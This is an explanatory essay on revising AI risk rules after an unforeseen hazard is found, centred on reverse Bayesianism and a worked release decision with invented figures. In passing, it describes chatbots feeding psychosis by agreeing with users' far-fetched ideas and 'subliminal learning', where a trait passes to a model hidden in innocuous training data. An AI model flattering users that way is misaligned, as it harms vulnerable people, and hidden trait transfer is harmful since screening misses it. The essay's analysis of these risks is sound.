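# How regulators and AI labs should revise their rules when an unforeseen kind of hazard is discovered

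## What it means to discover a hazard nobody had listed

Safety rules for dangerous technologies usually begin with a list of hazards. Engineers and project managers call this a risk register, which they keep up to date. It records each hazard's estimated likelihood and severity, who is responsible for it, and the planned response. AI companies have built their safety policies on lists like these, with entries such as help in making biological weapons, and lawmakers have done something similar.

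Sometimes a new model turns out to be capable of a kind of harm that nobody had put in the risk register. The register then has no likelihood, owner or response for that harm. People also estimated its figures for the older hazards while believing that the register covered everything that mattered. The regulator or company has to decide what to do with those figures, and with the limits and promises based on them.

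### Rules that wait for a named capability

The leading AI companies state many of their promises as if-then commitments. If a model reaches a specified capability, the company will either have specified safeguards in place or stop work. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, illustrates it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) with a model that could guide a malicious user through making a chemical or biological weapon. Once a model can do that, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. The level of ability that triggers the commitment is the capability threshold, and Karnofsky calls the capability itself a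 "tripwire".

Part of the appeal of commitments tied to capability thresholds is political. People who expect dangerous models very soon and people who expect them never can sign the same commitment, because it requires little beyond testing until a model nears the threshold. But the commitment can only cover capabilities that somebody has described well enough to test for. If a model is dangerous in some other way, it crosses no threshold and the commitment never takes effect.

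More testing narrows this gap but doesn't close it. A single lie in a hundred trials shows that a model can lie, but finding none doesn't rule it out. The Centre for Future Generations, in *AI governance challenges part 1*, compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. Larger models have sometimes gained an ability abruptly, such as answering questions in Farsi, and users have accidentally found behaviour that no developer would have thought to look for. Early versions of ChatGPT replied with a definition of "distribute" when a user asked them to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". That response was harmless, but it shows how a model can reach millions of people with behaviour that its makers have never seen.

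### Four situations that people call unforeseen

The word "unforeseen" covers at least four situations, and they need different repairs.

In the mildest case, everyone knew of the hazard but had estimated it wrongly. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, reports 46 experts' estimates of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected no system to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model could already do it by April 2025. Forecasters have also overestimated AI's effects. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared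 predictions with the results of a randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work, and found that AI helped the novices less than most respondents had expected.

A hazard can also be familiar even though nobody can estimate its probability. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. Cryptographers have never ruled out such weaknesses, since they come to trust a system because it survives repeated attempts to break it, and the two companies were testing their models for the ability to find them. But nobody can calculate from a system's record against human attackers how often a new kind of attacker will succeed. (The companies do not classify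 the episode themselves; this classification is inferred from what they disclosed.) The economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921. Donald Rumsfeld made the related phrase "known unknowns" famous in 2002, though engineers knew the distinction behind it by the 1950s (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016).

In other cases, an expert had described the hazard but the rules left it out. In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard argued in an editorial that chatbots might set off psychosis in predisposed people, especially by agreeing with far-fetched ideas. There were no verified cases at the time, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis*. Augustin (2025), in *KI-assoziierte Psychose*, dates the hypothesis to August 2023 and describes cases that the American press has since reported. OpenAI had long run baseline safety tests for suicide and self-harm.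 In October 2025, more than two years after the editorial, it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it was adding emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. It estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the estimate does not establish that the chatbot caused them. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, still call their account of the mechanism provisional.

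The last situation is a hazard that nobody had imagined, and convincing examples are scarce. A fair candidate is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told one language model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers, and it sometimes became fond of cats too, although the data never mentioned them. A developer who screened that data for harmful content would find nothing to remove. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) calls the result surprising, but its title attributes the effect to one popular low-cost training method, so how widely the hazard applies is in dispute. It is even harder to establish that nobody had imagined it beforehand.

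Dated documents usually show which of the four cases applies. If the rule already had an entry for the hazard before the discovery, or a routine test for it existed, and the entry or test carried a probability, that probability was wrong. If it carried none, the probability was unknown. If there was neither an entry nor a test, but outsiders had published a description of the hazard, the people who wrote the rule left out something they could have found. If a search finds no such description, the hazard counts as one that nobody had conceived of, but only provisionally, because an old memo can always surface.

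Most surprises seem to fall into one of the other three groups. *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, published by GARP, an association of risk managers, points out that people largely ignored warnings before the global financial crisis and the damage from hurricanes Katrina and Sandy. These examples don't establish how common ignored warnings are, but the AI cases above tend to follow the same pattern.

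Risk researchers disagree about whether to separate hazards nobody knew about from those that were overlooked or judged too improbable. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, applies the term "black swan" to three kinds of extreme event: those unknown to everyone, those known to others but not to us, and those we had judged too improbable to worry about. Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, replied that the term should cover only unknown unknowns because the wider use leads to bad risk management. Their worry looks right for AI rules. If a company calls a hazard "unforeseeable" when it had misjudged the probability or missed what others already knew, it will not investigate why its forecast was poor or whose work it should have read.

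Decision theorists draw the line differently, relative to the person deciding. According to Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), people are aware of a possibility if they could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Otherwise they are unaware of it, which differs from thinking it improbable because they do not have it in mind at all. They may be unaware because the science does not yet exist, as with early industrialists and the greenhouse effect, or because they are absent-minded.

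Under this definition, a lab that omitted a hazard may or may not have been unaware of it. OpenAI does not say whether its staff had thought of the hazard it omitted. If they had read Østergaard in 2023 and decided that testing could wait, they made an ordinary judgement about a possibility they had in mind. If none of them had thought of it, their awareness grew later, just as it would have if nobody anywhere had thought of it. The theory of growing awareness therefore applies to more than the rare hazard that is new to everyone.

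### A release decision with invented numbers

The figures in the following example are invented. A company must decide whether to release a model and considers three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release goes well | 0.90 | +10 | +9.0 |
| Someone misuses the model | 0.07 | −50 | −3.5 |
| The model causes an accident | 0.03 | −80 | −2.4 |
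| Expected value | | | +3.1 |

These three outcomes form the company's state space, the set of mutually exclusive outcomes that a decision maker considers. The expected value of releasing the model is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability, here 9 − 3.5 − 2.4 = +3.1. Holding the model back has a value of zero. The company's rule is to release whenever the expected value of releasing is above zero, so it releases.

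Suppose further testing had first ruled out the accident. In Bayesian decision theory, the standard way to update on such news is conditionalisation, which sets the new probability of an outcome to its old probability given what one has just learned. After learning A, the probability of B becomes P(A and B) / P(A). The company removes the accident and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.97 so that they again add up to one. The chance that the release goes well rises to about 0.928, the chance of misuse to about 0.072, and the expected value to about +5.7.

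Forecasters can even do this work in advance. The 1.5% in the epidemic survey was a probability given a particular piece of news about virology. When the result for o3 came in, an expert whose estimates matched both medians only had to replace 0.3% with 1.5%, if nothing else had changed.

Now the company discovers a third hazard, of a kind that its register does not contain, and the loss would be 500.

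Conditionalisation cannot deal with this, because it only scales the probabilities that outcomes already have, according to how well each outcome fits the evidence. An outcome that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the evidence. The third hazard had no row in the table, so it had no probability to scale, not even zero, and nobody had asked how probable any test result would be if the hazard were real. Steele and Stefánsson make the general point in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that conditionalisation applies when people learn that something they had already entertained is true, and that it is an open question whether its spirit of minimal change extends to ideas that are new to them.

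Awareness growth means coming to consider a possibility one had not considered before, and it takes two basic forms. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate them with a tenant who is wondering whether to buy a flat. The tenant has considered that the rent might or might not go up. Then it occurs to them that the landlord might sell, which would leave no flat to rent at any price. This is expansion, because the new possibility lies outside everything they had considered. Later they realise that interest rates might rise. This is refinement, because it splits each possibility they already had into one version with higher rates and one without. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) represents expansion as enlarging the underlying space Ω to Ω ∪ Ω′, and refinement as allowing finer distinctions within an unchanged Ω.

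Whether a discovery is a refinement or an expansion can depend on what people had tacitly assumed. In Steele and Stefánsson's other example, a conservationist considers releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She knows that the moth may or may not eat the cactus, but overlooks that it might eat native plants and become a pest itself. The discovery is a refinement if her two possibilities left open what else the moth might do, and an expansion if she had taken for granted that it would not be a pest.

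The company's table has the same ambiguity. "The release goes well" may have meant only that there was no misuse or accident. In that case, the 0.90 included the third hazard without anyone noticing, and both that probability and the +10 beside it described a mixture of good and terrible releases. If "goes well" was meant literally, the hazard lies outside all three rows.

In either case the old probabilities already add up to one, so any probability given to the third hazard must be taken from them. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, reverse Bayesianism, that would leave the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. Other theorists would have reserved some probability beforehand for "something not on this list". Neither idea yet determines how large the new probability should be. With a loss of 500 against an expected gain of 3.1, its size could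 easily change the decision to release.

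## Karni and Vierø's rule: keep the old odds

Suppose the company gives the third hazard a probability of δ, its new-hazard share. The least disruptive way to make room for it is to shrink the three old probabilities by the same proportion. Misuse then stays 7/3 times as likely as an accident, as it was before the discovery. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive this rule from assumptions about how a consistent person chooses between options. The *American Economic Review* published the theory in 2013.

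### Building states out of acts and consequences

Karni and Vierø start from the acts a person could take and the consequences those acts could have, rather than taking a list of states as given, as decision theorists often do. They define a state as a function that assigns one consequence to every act, so anyone who knew the true state would know what each act would lead to.

Take a company that can release a model or hold it back, and suppose that the only consequences are harm and no harm. That gives four states:

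| State | If the company releases | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no harm | no harm |
| 2 | harm | no harm |
| 3 | no harm | harm |
| 4 | harm | harm |

State 3 looks odd, but it would be the true state if holding back led a competitor to release a more dangerous model. In general, m acts and n consequences give nᵐ states, so here there are 2² = 4. All four are "conceivable", but the company may think some of them are impossible. If it is sure that holding back does no harm, it gives states 3 and 4 a probability of zero, and only states 1 and 2 are "feasible".

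A person can then discover three different things. (The AI examples are applications of the theory and do not come from Karni and Vierø.)

The discovery may be a new consequence. With two acts, a third consequence adds five states to the old four, making 3² = 9, so this is an expansion. Karni and Vierø's example is syphilis, which was new to Europeans, although they already knew that sex could transmit disease. Subliminal learning is a reasonable AI counterpart. Developers already trained models on the output of other models, but had not considered that a preference for a particular animal could pass between them through lists of numbers.

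The discovery may instead be a new act. Three acts and two consequences give 2³ = 8 states, a refinement of the old four, because each of those splits in two according to what the new act would lead to. When Enrico Fermi produced the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1942, he had found a new way to get electricity and explosions, which were already familiar. A regulator who has only thought about chatbots might likewise learn that developers can also release a model as an agent that operates the user's computer. The agent is a new way of bringing about old consequences such as fraud and stolen data.

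Finally, the discovery may be a new link between a known act and a known consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and did not realise that the water bred the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever. In AI, talking to a chatbot and becoming psychotic were both familiar, but a safety team that had ruled out any connection would have had to revise that view after Østergaard's editorial. The number of conceivable states stays the same, but some rise from zero probability to a positive one. Steele and Stefánsson's definition does not count this as unawareness, since the person already had the possibility in mind. But conditionalisation cannot raise a probability from zero, so a Bayesian needs another rule here too.

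### Why the odds stay the same

Karni and Vierø assume that the person maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery. The person can therefore rank all the available options consistently at each point, much as the company does using expected value. Two more assumptions connect these rankings.

The first is that attitudes to risk do not change. If the company preferred a certain gain of 3 to a coin toss between +10 and −5, it still does once it knows about the third hazard.

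The second concerns options that differ only in the old states. For example, one bet might pay 30 units of value if someone misuses the model, and another 70 if the model causes an accident. At probabilities of 0.07 and 0.03, both bets are worth 2.1, so the company is indifferent between them. Because neither bet pays anything if the third hazard occurs, Karni and Vierø assume that the company will remain indifferent after the discovery. This requires its new probabilities for misuse and accident to stay in the ratio 7 to 3.

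Their proof generalises this. Write π₀ for the old probabilities and π₁ for the new ones, and compare two options that have the same outcome in every new state. The new states add the same amount to the expected utility of both, so those terms cancel. What remains is a comparison over the old states, weighted by π₁, and by assumption it must come out as it did under π₀. This holds for every such pair of options. An older theorem, by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, establishes that only one set of probabilities can produce a given set of rankings. So if one takes the new probabilities of the old states and rescales them to add up to one, the result has to be π₀. For any two old feasible states s and t, it follows that

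π₁(s) / π₁(t) = π₀(s) / π₀(t).

The same formula covers a new link. For a new act it needs a small change, because each old state s has become an event E(s), a set of finer states that agree on what the old acts would do:

π₁(E(s)) / π₁(E(t)) = π₀(s) / π₀(t).

Together, these events cover all the new states, so each has the same probability as its old state. If a company discovers that it could also release a model to a few vetted customers, a state with probability 0.07 becomes two states whose probabilities add up to 0.07. A new act therefore leaves the old probabilities unchanged, whereas a new consequence reduces them.

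The name comes from running the process backwards. If the company later learns that the third hazard is impossible, ordinary conditionalisation removes it and restores the probabilities to 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03.

Decades of experiments have found that many people do not maximise expected utility. Karni and Vierø's *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* derives the rule without assuming that they do. A person still needs a single set of probabilities, but may weigh gambles differently, for instance by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. The consistency assumption is also weaker, because it covers only the choice between a bet on an old state and a lottery with known odds, whereas it previously covered every pair of options that agree on the new states. A board that fears catastrophe more than an expected-value calculation would justify can therefore also follow the rule,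 although it would not decide on the release in the same way as one that relied on that calculation.

### The release decision turns on δ

In this framework, the company's problem has two acts, releasing and holding back, and four consequences: a good release, misuse, an accident, and no release. That makes 4² = 16 conceivable states. But the company is certain that holding back means no release and that releasing leads to one of the other three consequences, so only three states are feasible. These are the rows of its table. If the third hazard can arise only from releasing, its discovery adds one feasible state.

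With δ = 0.05, each old entry keeps 95% of its probability:

| Outcome | Before | After | Value | New probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The release goes well | 0.90 | 0.855 | +10 | +8.55 |
| Someone misuses the model | 0.07 | 0.0665 | −50 | −3.33 |
| The model causes an accident | 0.03 | 0.0285 | −80 | −2.28 |
| The third hazard occurs | none | 0.05 | −500 | −25.00 |
| Expected value | | | | about −22.1 |

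The company should hold the model back, and by a wide margin. For any other δ, the old outcomes contribute (1 − δ) × 3.1 and the new one contributes −500δ, so the expected value is 3.1 − 503.1δ. This reaches zero at δ = 3.1/503.1, or about 0.6%, and the company should release the model only if δ is below that.

Whether the discovery was an expansion or a refinement makes little difference here. If "goes well" had included the third hazard all along, a natural extension of the rule would take δ entirely out of the 0.90 and leave the probabilities of misuse and accident unchanged. Assuming +10 was the value of a release that really does go well, the expected value becomes 3.1 − 510δ, which also reaches zero when δ is about 0.6%.

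The rule does not determine δ. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory also specifies only how people should revise their initial probabilities, not what those should be, and economists infer them from people's choices. Karni and Vierø propose to infer the probability of a new event the same way, from choices people make after the discovery.

This is a fair answer for an economist who wants to predict behaviour, but it is much less useful to a company that needs to know δ to make its choice. The decision in the example depends on whether δ is above or below 0.6%, and a company could follow the rule and defend either decision.

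The rule does make δ easier to estimate, because the safety team only has to compare the new hazard with a known one. Suppose the team cannot put a probability on the third hazard but judges it a tenth as likely as misuse. Then δ = 0.1 × 0.07 × (1 − δ), so δ is about 0.7% and the company holds back. If the team thinks it a twentieth as likely, δ is about 0.35% and the company releases. The decision changes at a ratio of about one eleventh. Few teams could tell a tenth from a twentieth for a hazard they had just discovered, so they may not yet know whether the release is worth it.

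### Dividing δ between several acts

When more than one act can bring about the new consequence, someone has to choose both δ and how to divide it among the new states. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) determine the division by adding an assumption called act independence. It holds that knowing what one act would lead to gives no information about what another would lead to, as with two separate slot machines.

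Suppose a company sells two unrelated products and discovers a hazard that the first could cause with probability 0.04 and the second with probability 0.02. If the products are independent, both would cause it with probability 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0008, and neither would with probability 0.96 × 0.98 = 0.9408. Every old state therefore keeps 94.08% of its probability, and δ is 0.0592. Chakravarty and colleagues' formulas also fix the probability of each remaining state. For a new link, they take δ from the old feasible states in proportion to their probabilities and distribute it over the newly possible states in the same proportions. For a new act that leads to some consequence with probability δ, each old state of probability p has a finer state in which the act has that consequence, and that finer state has probability δp.

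They warn that the outcomes are often not independent. Whether fracking contaminates groundwater probably has little to do with whether imported liquefied gas explodes. But the risk of catching HIV from a shared needle and the risk of catching it from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. AI products will often resemble the HIV case, because companies build many of them on the same underlying model. If the two products in the example share a model, the second might cause the hazard only in cases where the first does. The probability that both would cause it is then 0.02, which is 25 times the figure under independence, while δ falls to 0.04. If the outcomes aren't independent, the company also needs to know how closely they are correlated, and it will rarely have the data for a newly discovered hazard.

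Even where act independence holds, it does not supply δ, the number that decides the release. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the person learns the probability of the hazard for each act as part of the discovery. In the release example, only one act is risky and there is only one new feasible state, so all of δ goes there and the assumption adds nothing. Their related work on accident law suggests one way to obtain δ. When a court decides a negligence case and announces a new standard of care, other potential injurers learn about the danger and its probability without discovering it themselves. A regulator that investigated a new AI hazard and published an estimate could inform AI labs in the same way. This extends their argument, though they mention AI as a possible application of their results.

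### Why an institution might want the rule

In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster complained that consumer theory couldn't handle a new product without throwing away everything known about a person's preferences and starting again. Karni and Vierø quote the complaint because their own rule avoids this problem. It keeps the information in the old picture of the world, even after a discovery shows that picture to be false.

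The rule also has a political use for companies and regulators, because a surprise gives people a chance to reopen old disputes about the risk register. A product team can argue that a register with such a gap can't be trusted on misuse either, and that 7% was always too high. A safety team can use the same gap to argue for 15%. Under the rule, neither argument is enough, because the discovery changes only δ. Anyone who wants to change the ratio of misuse to accidents has to bring evidence about misuse or accidents. An auditor can check compliance by comparing that ratio before and after the discovery.

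The auditor needs the written probabilities, though, because the auditor can learn very little from the decision alone. A company that holds its model back may have kept the old odds and set δ at 5%, or it may have quietly raised its estimate of accidents. Chakravarty and colleagues report a related criticism, made by Chambers and Hayashi in 2018, that once a new consequence is discovered, the theory does not uniquely predict people's choices among the acts actually open to them.

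The rule can also push a probability below a fixed threshold. Suppose the company's policy requires extra safeguards whenever the probability of misuse is at least 7%. Before the discovery the probability is exactly 7%, so the safeguards apply. With δ = 0.05 it falls to 6.65% and the safeguards lapse, although nobody has learned anything reassuring about misuse. The company can prevent this by applying the threshold to the probability of misuse given that no newly discovered hazard occurs, which stays at 0.0665/0.95 = 7%.

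### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested both the rule and the assumption that discoveries don't change attitudes to risk. The assumption matters to the company because if a surprise made the board more cautious, it would weigh even the old gains and losses differently, and its break-even point would no longer be 0.6%.

In *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, Ma and Schipper (2017) had 437 participants choose repeatedly between a lottery and sure payments of $9 to $16.50. There were three phases of 16 choices, and the lottery was the same in the first and third. In the second, 82 participants saw a different lottery with prizes of $14, $20 and $25, and were not told that it could also pay $8 or nothing. If they drew one of these hidden outcomes, they saw a notice on the screen saying it was a surprise. Other groups knew that some outcomes were hidden,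 or saw all the outcomes but not all the odds, and a control group had full information. Afterwards, the groups did not differ significantly in how much they valued the original lottery or in how much their valuations had changed since the first phase.

Ma and Schipper call this result preliminary because they measured attitudes to only one lottery. But *Past experience of uncertainty affects risk aversion* (2016), by Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov, had already found that people who had made choices with very imperfect knowledge of the possible outcomes were later less willing to choose high-variance lotteries. The question is therefore open even for stakes of a few dollars. Chakravarty and colleagues note that Dominiak and Tserenjigmid proved in 2018 that unchanged risk attitudes follow from the theory's other assumptions. If attitudes to risk do shift, at least one of those assumptions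 must also be false.

The rule itself has done better. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2022), Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues ran an experiment with 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. They filled an urn with 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, and let participants watch 20 draws before estimating the share of each prize. Then they brought out a second urn, revealed a new prize worth either 15 or 375 tokens, and poured the urn's 15 balls into the first. In half of the design they had warned participants that new balls might appear, and in the other half they had said that the urn contained "two and only two prizes".

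Participants lowered both old estimates by about the right amount. In the group that had no warning and saw the low prize, the estimates fell by 0.10 and 0.13, while the true shares fell by 0.08 and 0.12. The average ratio between the two estimates barely moved. Becker and colleagues found no significant change in three of the four groups. In the fourth, which had a warning and saw the high prize, the change was statistically significant but averaged only 0.007.

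Individual participants varied a lot around these averages. Only 68 of 343 kept their ratio exactly constant, and most of the others moved it slightly up or down. People seem to follow the rule only roughly, with no consistent bias, rather than each following it exactly.

In a second experiment, at Warwick, 174 participants drew marbles from virtual urns. After each of 30 draws, they estimated how many of the 100 marbles were of each colour they had seen and how many were of colours they had not. When new colours appeared, none of the nine average ratios that Becker and colleagues tested changed significantly after correction for multiple tests. But the software had a button for re-entering the previous estimate, and many people evidently used it. When a third colour appeared in the second task, 75 of 169 participants kept the ratio between their two old estimates constant, and 46 of those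 left both estimates unchanged.

The experiments also produced two findings about δ. In the first experiment, participants could leave room for unseen prizes by giving estimates that added up to less than 100%. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 gave estimates that added up to exactly 100%, and the warning made almost no difference. In the second, where the screen asked explicitly about unseen colours, about a third still expected another new colour after the last draw. People are much more likely to allow for something unlisted if the form has a line for it. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) also report in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a presentation of the same experiments, that participants gave a larger total once a new colour had its own line than they had previously given to unseen colours as a group. A company that estimates δ just after a discovery may inflate its estimate in the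 same way.

In both experiments, however, keeping the old odds was the right answer, because adding new balls to an urn does not change the balls already there. The results are therefore evidence that people can apply the rule where it is correct, but not evidence about whether a real discovery is like a second urn. When registering a follow-up, Becker (2023) also noted in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes* that someone who carefully preserves the old ratios looks the same as someone who doesn't bother to rethink them.

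The follow-up had 241 participants, who drew 40 times from each of three urns. This time they knew that the urn's contents might change completely after the 30th draw in the first part, the 20th in the second and the 10th in the third. One group also knew that any new contents would be five equally common colours. A new colour could now be a sign that the old proportions no longer held. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) report in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* that when such a change was possible, people eventually replaced their old estimates with a completely different view of the urn.

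## When a discovery should change the old odds too

In Becker's last urn experiment, a new colour could mean that the whole urn had changed, so it was also evidence about the old colours. Real discoveries can work the same way. Several philosophers and economists argue that a sensible person will then break Karni and Vierø's rule, though they disagree about what should replace it.

### When the new possibility explains the old evidence

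In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, your partner has told you she is working late, but you see her go into your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You hadn't thought of that, and an affair now seems less likely compared with friendship. The visit that made you suspect an affair may have an innocent explanation, though you have learned no new fact about either of them.

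Steele and Stefánsson find the same pattern in science. Nineteenth-century physicists had views about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed, but they had not considered special relativity. After Einstein proposed it and they accepted it, their relative confidence in the two answers changed.

Both of these discoveries are expansions, but a refinement can change the odds too. You are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy when it occurs to you that the dialogue might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy dialogue. Because you associate easy dialogue with thrillers, a thriller now seems more likely. You already knew what the owner was like, but you couldn't connect that knowledge to the genre until you thought about how difficult the dialogue might be.

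The company with the release decision could be in the same position. (Here and below, the applications to its decision are not in the sources.) Suppose it estimated the chance of misuse at 7%, rather than 3%, because a pilot had produced a burst of questions about toxins, which the company took partly as grounds for suspecting misuse. An engineer then points out that the model can send questions to copies of itself, which nobody had considered, and that a faulty copy could have produced the burst. The more plausible this explanation is, the further the company should lower its estimate of misuse toward 3%, which would move the odds of misuse to accident from 7:3 toward even.

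Steele and Stefánsson consider three defenses of the rule. The first is that "an affair" means something different once a party is possible, so the old possibility has not really changed its odds. They think this defense is ad hoc and leaves the rule with little practical interest. The second is that the cinema-goer reasoned sloppily, since the owner's character was known all along. They answer that the new idea supplied a link the inference needed. The third divides the episode into two steps, in which awareness grows with the odds intact and a separate piece of learning then changes them. They object that nothing prompts the second step.

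That objection is weaker when applied to an institution. A company can add the new hazard on Monday without changing the old odds, then review the older entries on Friday, as long as it doesn't release the model in between.

Steele and Stefánsson would keep the odds of A to B only where the discovery is evidentially irrelevant to the comparison. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, sets out their formal version. Let N stand for "at least one of the new possibilities is true", and P₊ for probabilities after the discovery. The discovery is irrelevant to A versus B if N rules out both of them, or if

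P₊(A | N) / P₊(B | N) = P(A) / P(B).

If your partner and friend are planning a party, they are much more likely to be friends than to be having an affair, so the equation doesn't hold and there is no longer a reason to keep the old odds.

The other condition, that N rules out both misuse and an accident, is too easy to meet. The rows of the company's table exclude one another, so any hazard with its own row meets it. The restricted principle would then keep the odds at 7:3 even if the discovery had destroyed the evidence for them.

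### When the answer depends on how the register words its entries

Mahtani shows the weakness with a pair of cases. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give each of them a probability of 0.5. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so you also give 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then you realize there might be another tenant. If the rule covers every description, "Bob" and "a tenant" must stay equally likely, which leaves the other tenant with a probability of zero. It is more sensible to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and raise the probability of "a tenant". If you give the other tenant 0.2, Bob and the landlord get 0.4 each, and "a tenant" gets 0.6.

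Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you assign heads, tails and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. You then realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If you kept heads and the lion equally likely, at say 0.4 each, the probability of tails would rise to 0.6, which is absurd because the coin is still fair. Heads should stay at 0.5, and Stonehenge's probability should come entirely from the lion's.

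The two cases have the same logical form but need opposite treatment. Steele and Stefánsson's restricted principle allows the right answer about the flat but gives the wrong one about the coin, because heads and the lion both rule out Stonehenge. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule will get both cases right.

The same problem can arise in a risk register. Suppose the only accident the company had thought of was the model deleting a customer's data, so "accident" and "deleted data" both had a probability of 3%. The third hazard, with its loss of 500, turns out to be another kind of accident. If the 3% came from a record of past releases, in which three in every hundred led to an accident of any kind, the new kind was already included, and δ should come out of the 3%, as with the coin. If the 3% came from engineers' estimates of how often the model deletes data, accidents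 as a whole become more likely and the probability in every old row shrinks, as with the flat.

Which reading the company uses can decide whether it releases. On the coin reading, the probability δ moves from a loss of 80 to a loss of 500, so the expected value is 3.1 − 420δ and the break-even point is about 0.74%. On the flat reading, the expected value is 3.1 − 503.1δ, as before, and the break-even point is about 0.62%. If δ is 0.7%, the company releases on the coin reading (+0.16) but not on the flat reading (−0.42).

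Mahtani explains this by arguing that people have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. If the singer shouted something that showed they were a second tenant, you would be mildly surprised on a first visit to what looked like shared accommodation, but astonished if you had often stayed there and knew both men well. The difference must come from something in your earlier state of mind, and Mahtani thinks the same hidden attitudes determine which odds to keep. For a company, the equivalent is the source of each figure, which it can write down.

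Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, accepts that Mahtani's cases reveal a gap but thinks the rule can still hold. He argues that people should first revise their awareness, working out which of the possibilities they now recognise correspond to the old ones, and then extend their beliefs to the new possibilities. The rule applies at the second step. Roussos's model leaves the matching to them, but he proposes that they keep whatever earlier reasoning the discovery has not affected. The company would first have to make the difficult judgement of whether the old 3% belonged to "accident" or to "deleted data", and the rule would then give a definite answer.

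People may need no new rule if they had probabilities for the unconsidered possibilities all along. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism on related grounds. In one example, someone has a wrapped book and has thought only that it might contain a novel or poems. To be coherent, they must also have some probability for "something else". When short stories occur to them, they split "something else" into "short stories" and "something else still". On this view, all awareness growth is refinement, and conditionalisation handles any evidence that comes with it.

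De Canson argues that you can know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing its contents. If the book comes from a lover of experimental literature, you might be confident that it is neither a novel nor poetry, even if you have no idea what it is. De Canson is replying to critics who say nobody can put a probability on a catch-all whose contents they don't know.

De Canson's view would not help the company if the company meant its three rows literally. They add up to 100%, which leaves zero for "something else", so any possibility split off from "something else" would also get zero. The view also describes how to represent a discovery without settling whether rationality requires anything beyond coherence and conditionalisation.

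### Discoveries that rule things out

Karni and Vierø's original theory assumed that a discovery never eliminates an old possibility. *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) drops that assumption. For example, an injured athlete expects to compete next year whatever happens, and thinks a painkiller would give an even chance of competing next month. The athlete then discovers that the drug is highly addictive. This adds a consequence, never competing again, and rules out competing next month because rehabilitation would take too long. The revised rule keeps the old odds only among possibilities that remain possible after the discovery.

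Suppose the company finds that what it had listed as accidents could only have been early signs of the third hazard. The company then removes the accident row, because keeping it would count the same danger twice. The odds of a good release to misuse stay at 90:7. The average value of the old outcomes rises from 3.1 to about 5.7, so the break-even point for δ rises from 0.6% to about 1.1%.

Karni and colleagues also point out that timing matters. If the athlete has to decide after learning that the drug might end a career but before realising that it rules out next month, taking the drug may still look attractive. The same could happen to a company that decided between Monday's new entry and Friday's review.

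Evidence can also rule out part of a possibility. Evan Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* describes a patient who might have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The doctor explains that C has two variants, which the patient didn't know, and that the tests exclude one of them. If the patient divides C's probability equally between the variants, removing one and rescaling gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The odds of A to B are still 2:1, because the evidence doesn't contradict any part of either, but the odds of A to C rise from 2:1 to 4:1. Under Piermont's "extended Bayesianism", the odds between two old possibilities may change only if the evidence contradicts part of at least one of them. If it contradicts part of only one, the odds must not shift in that one's favour.

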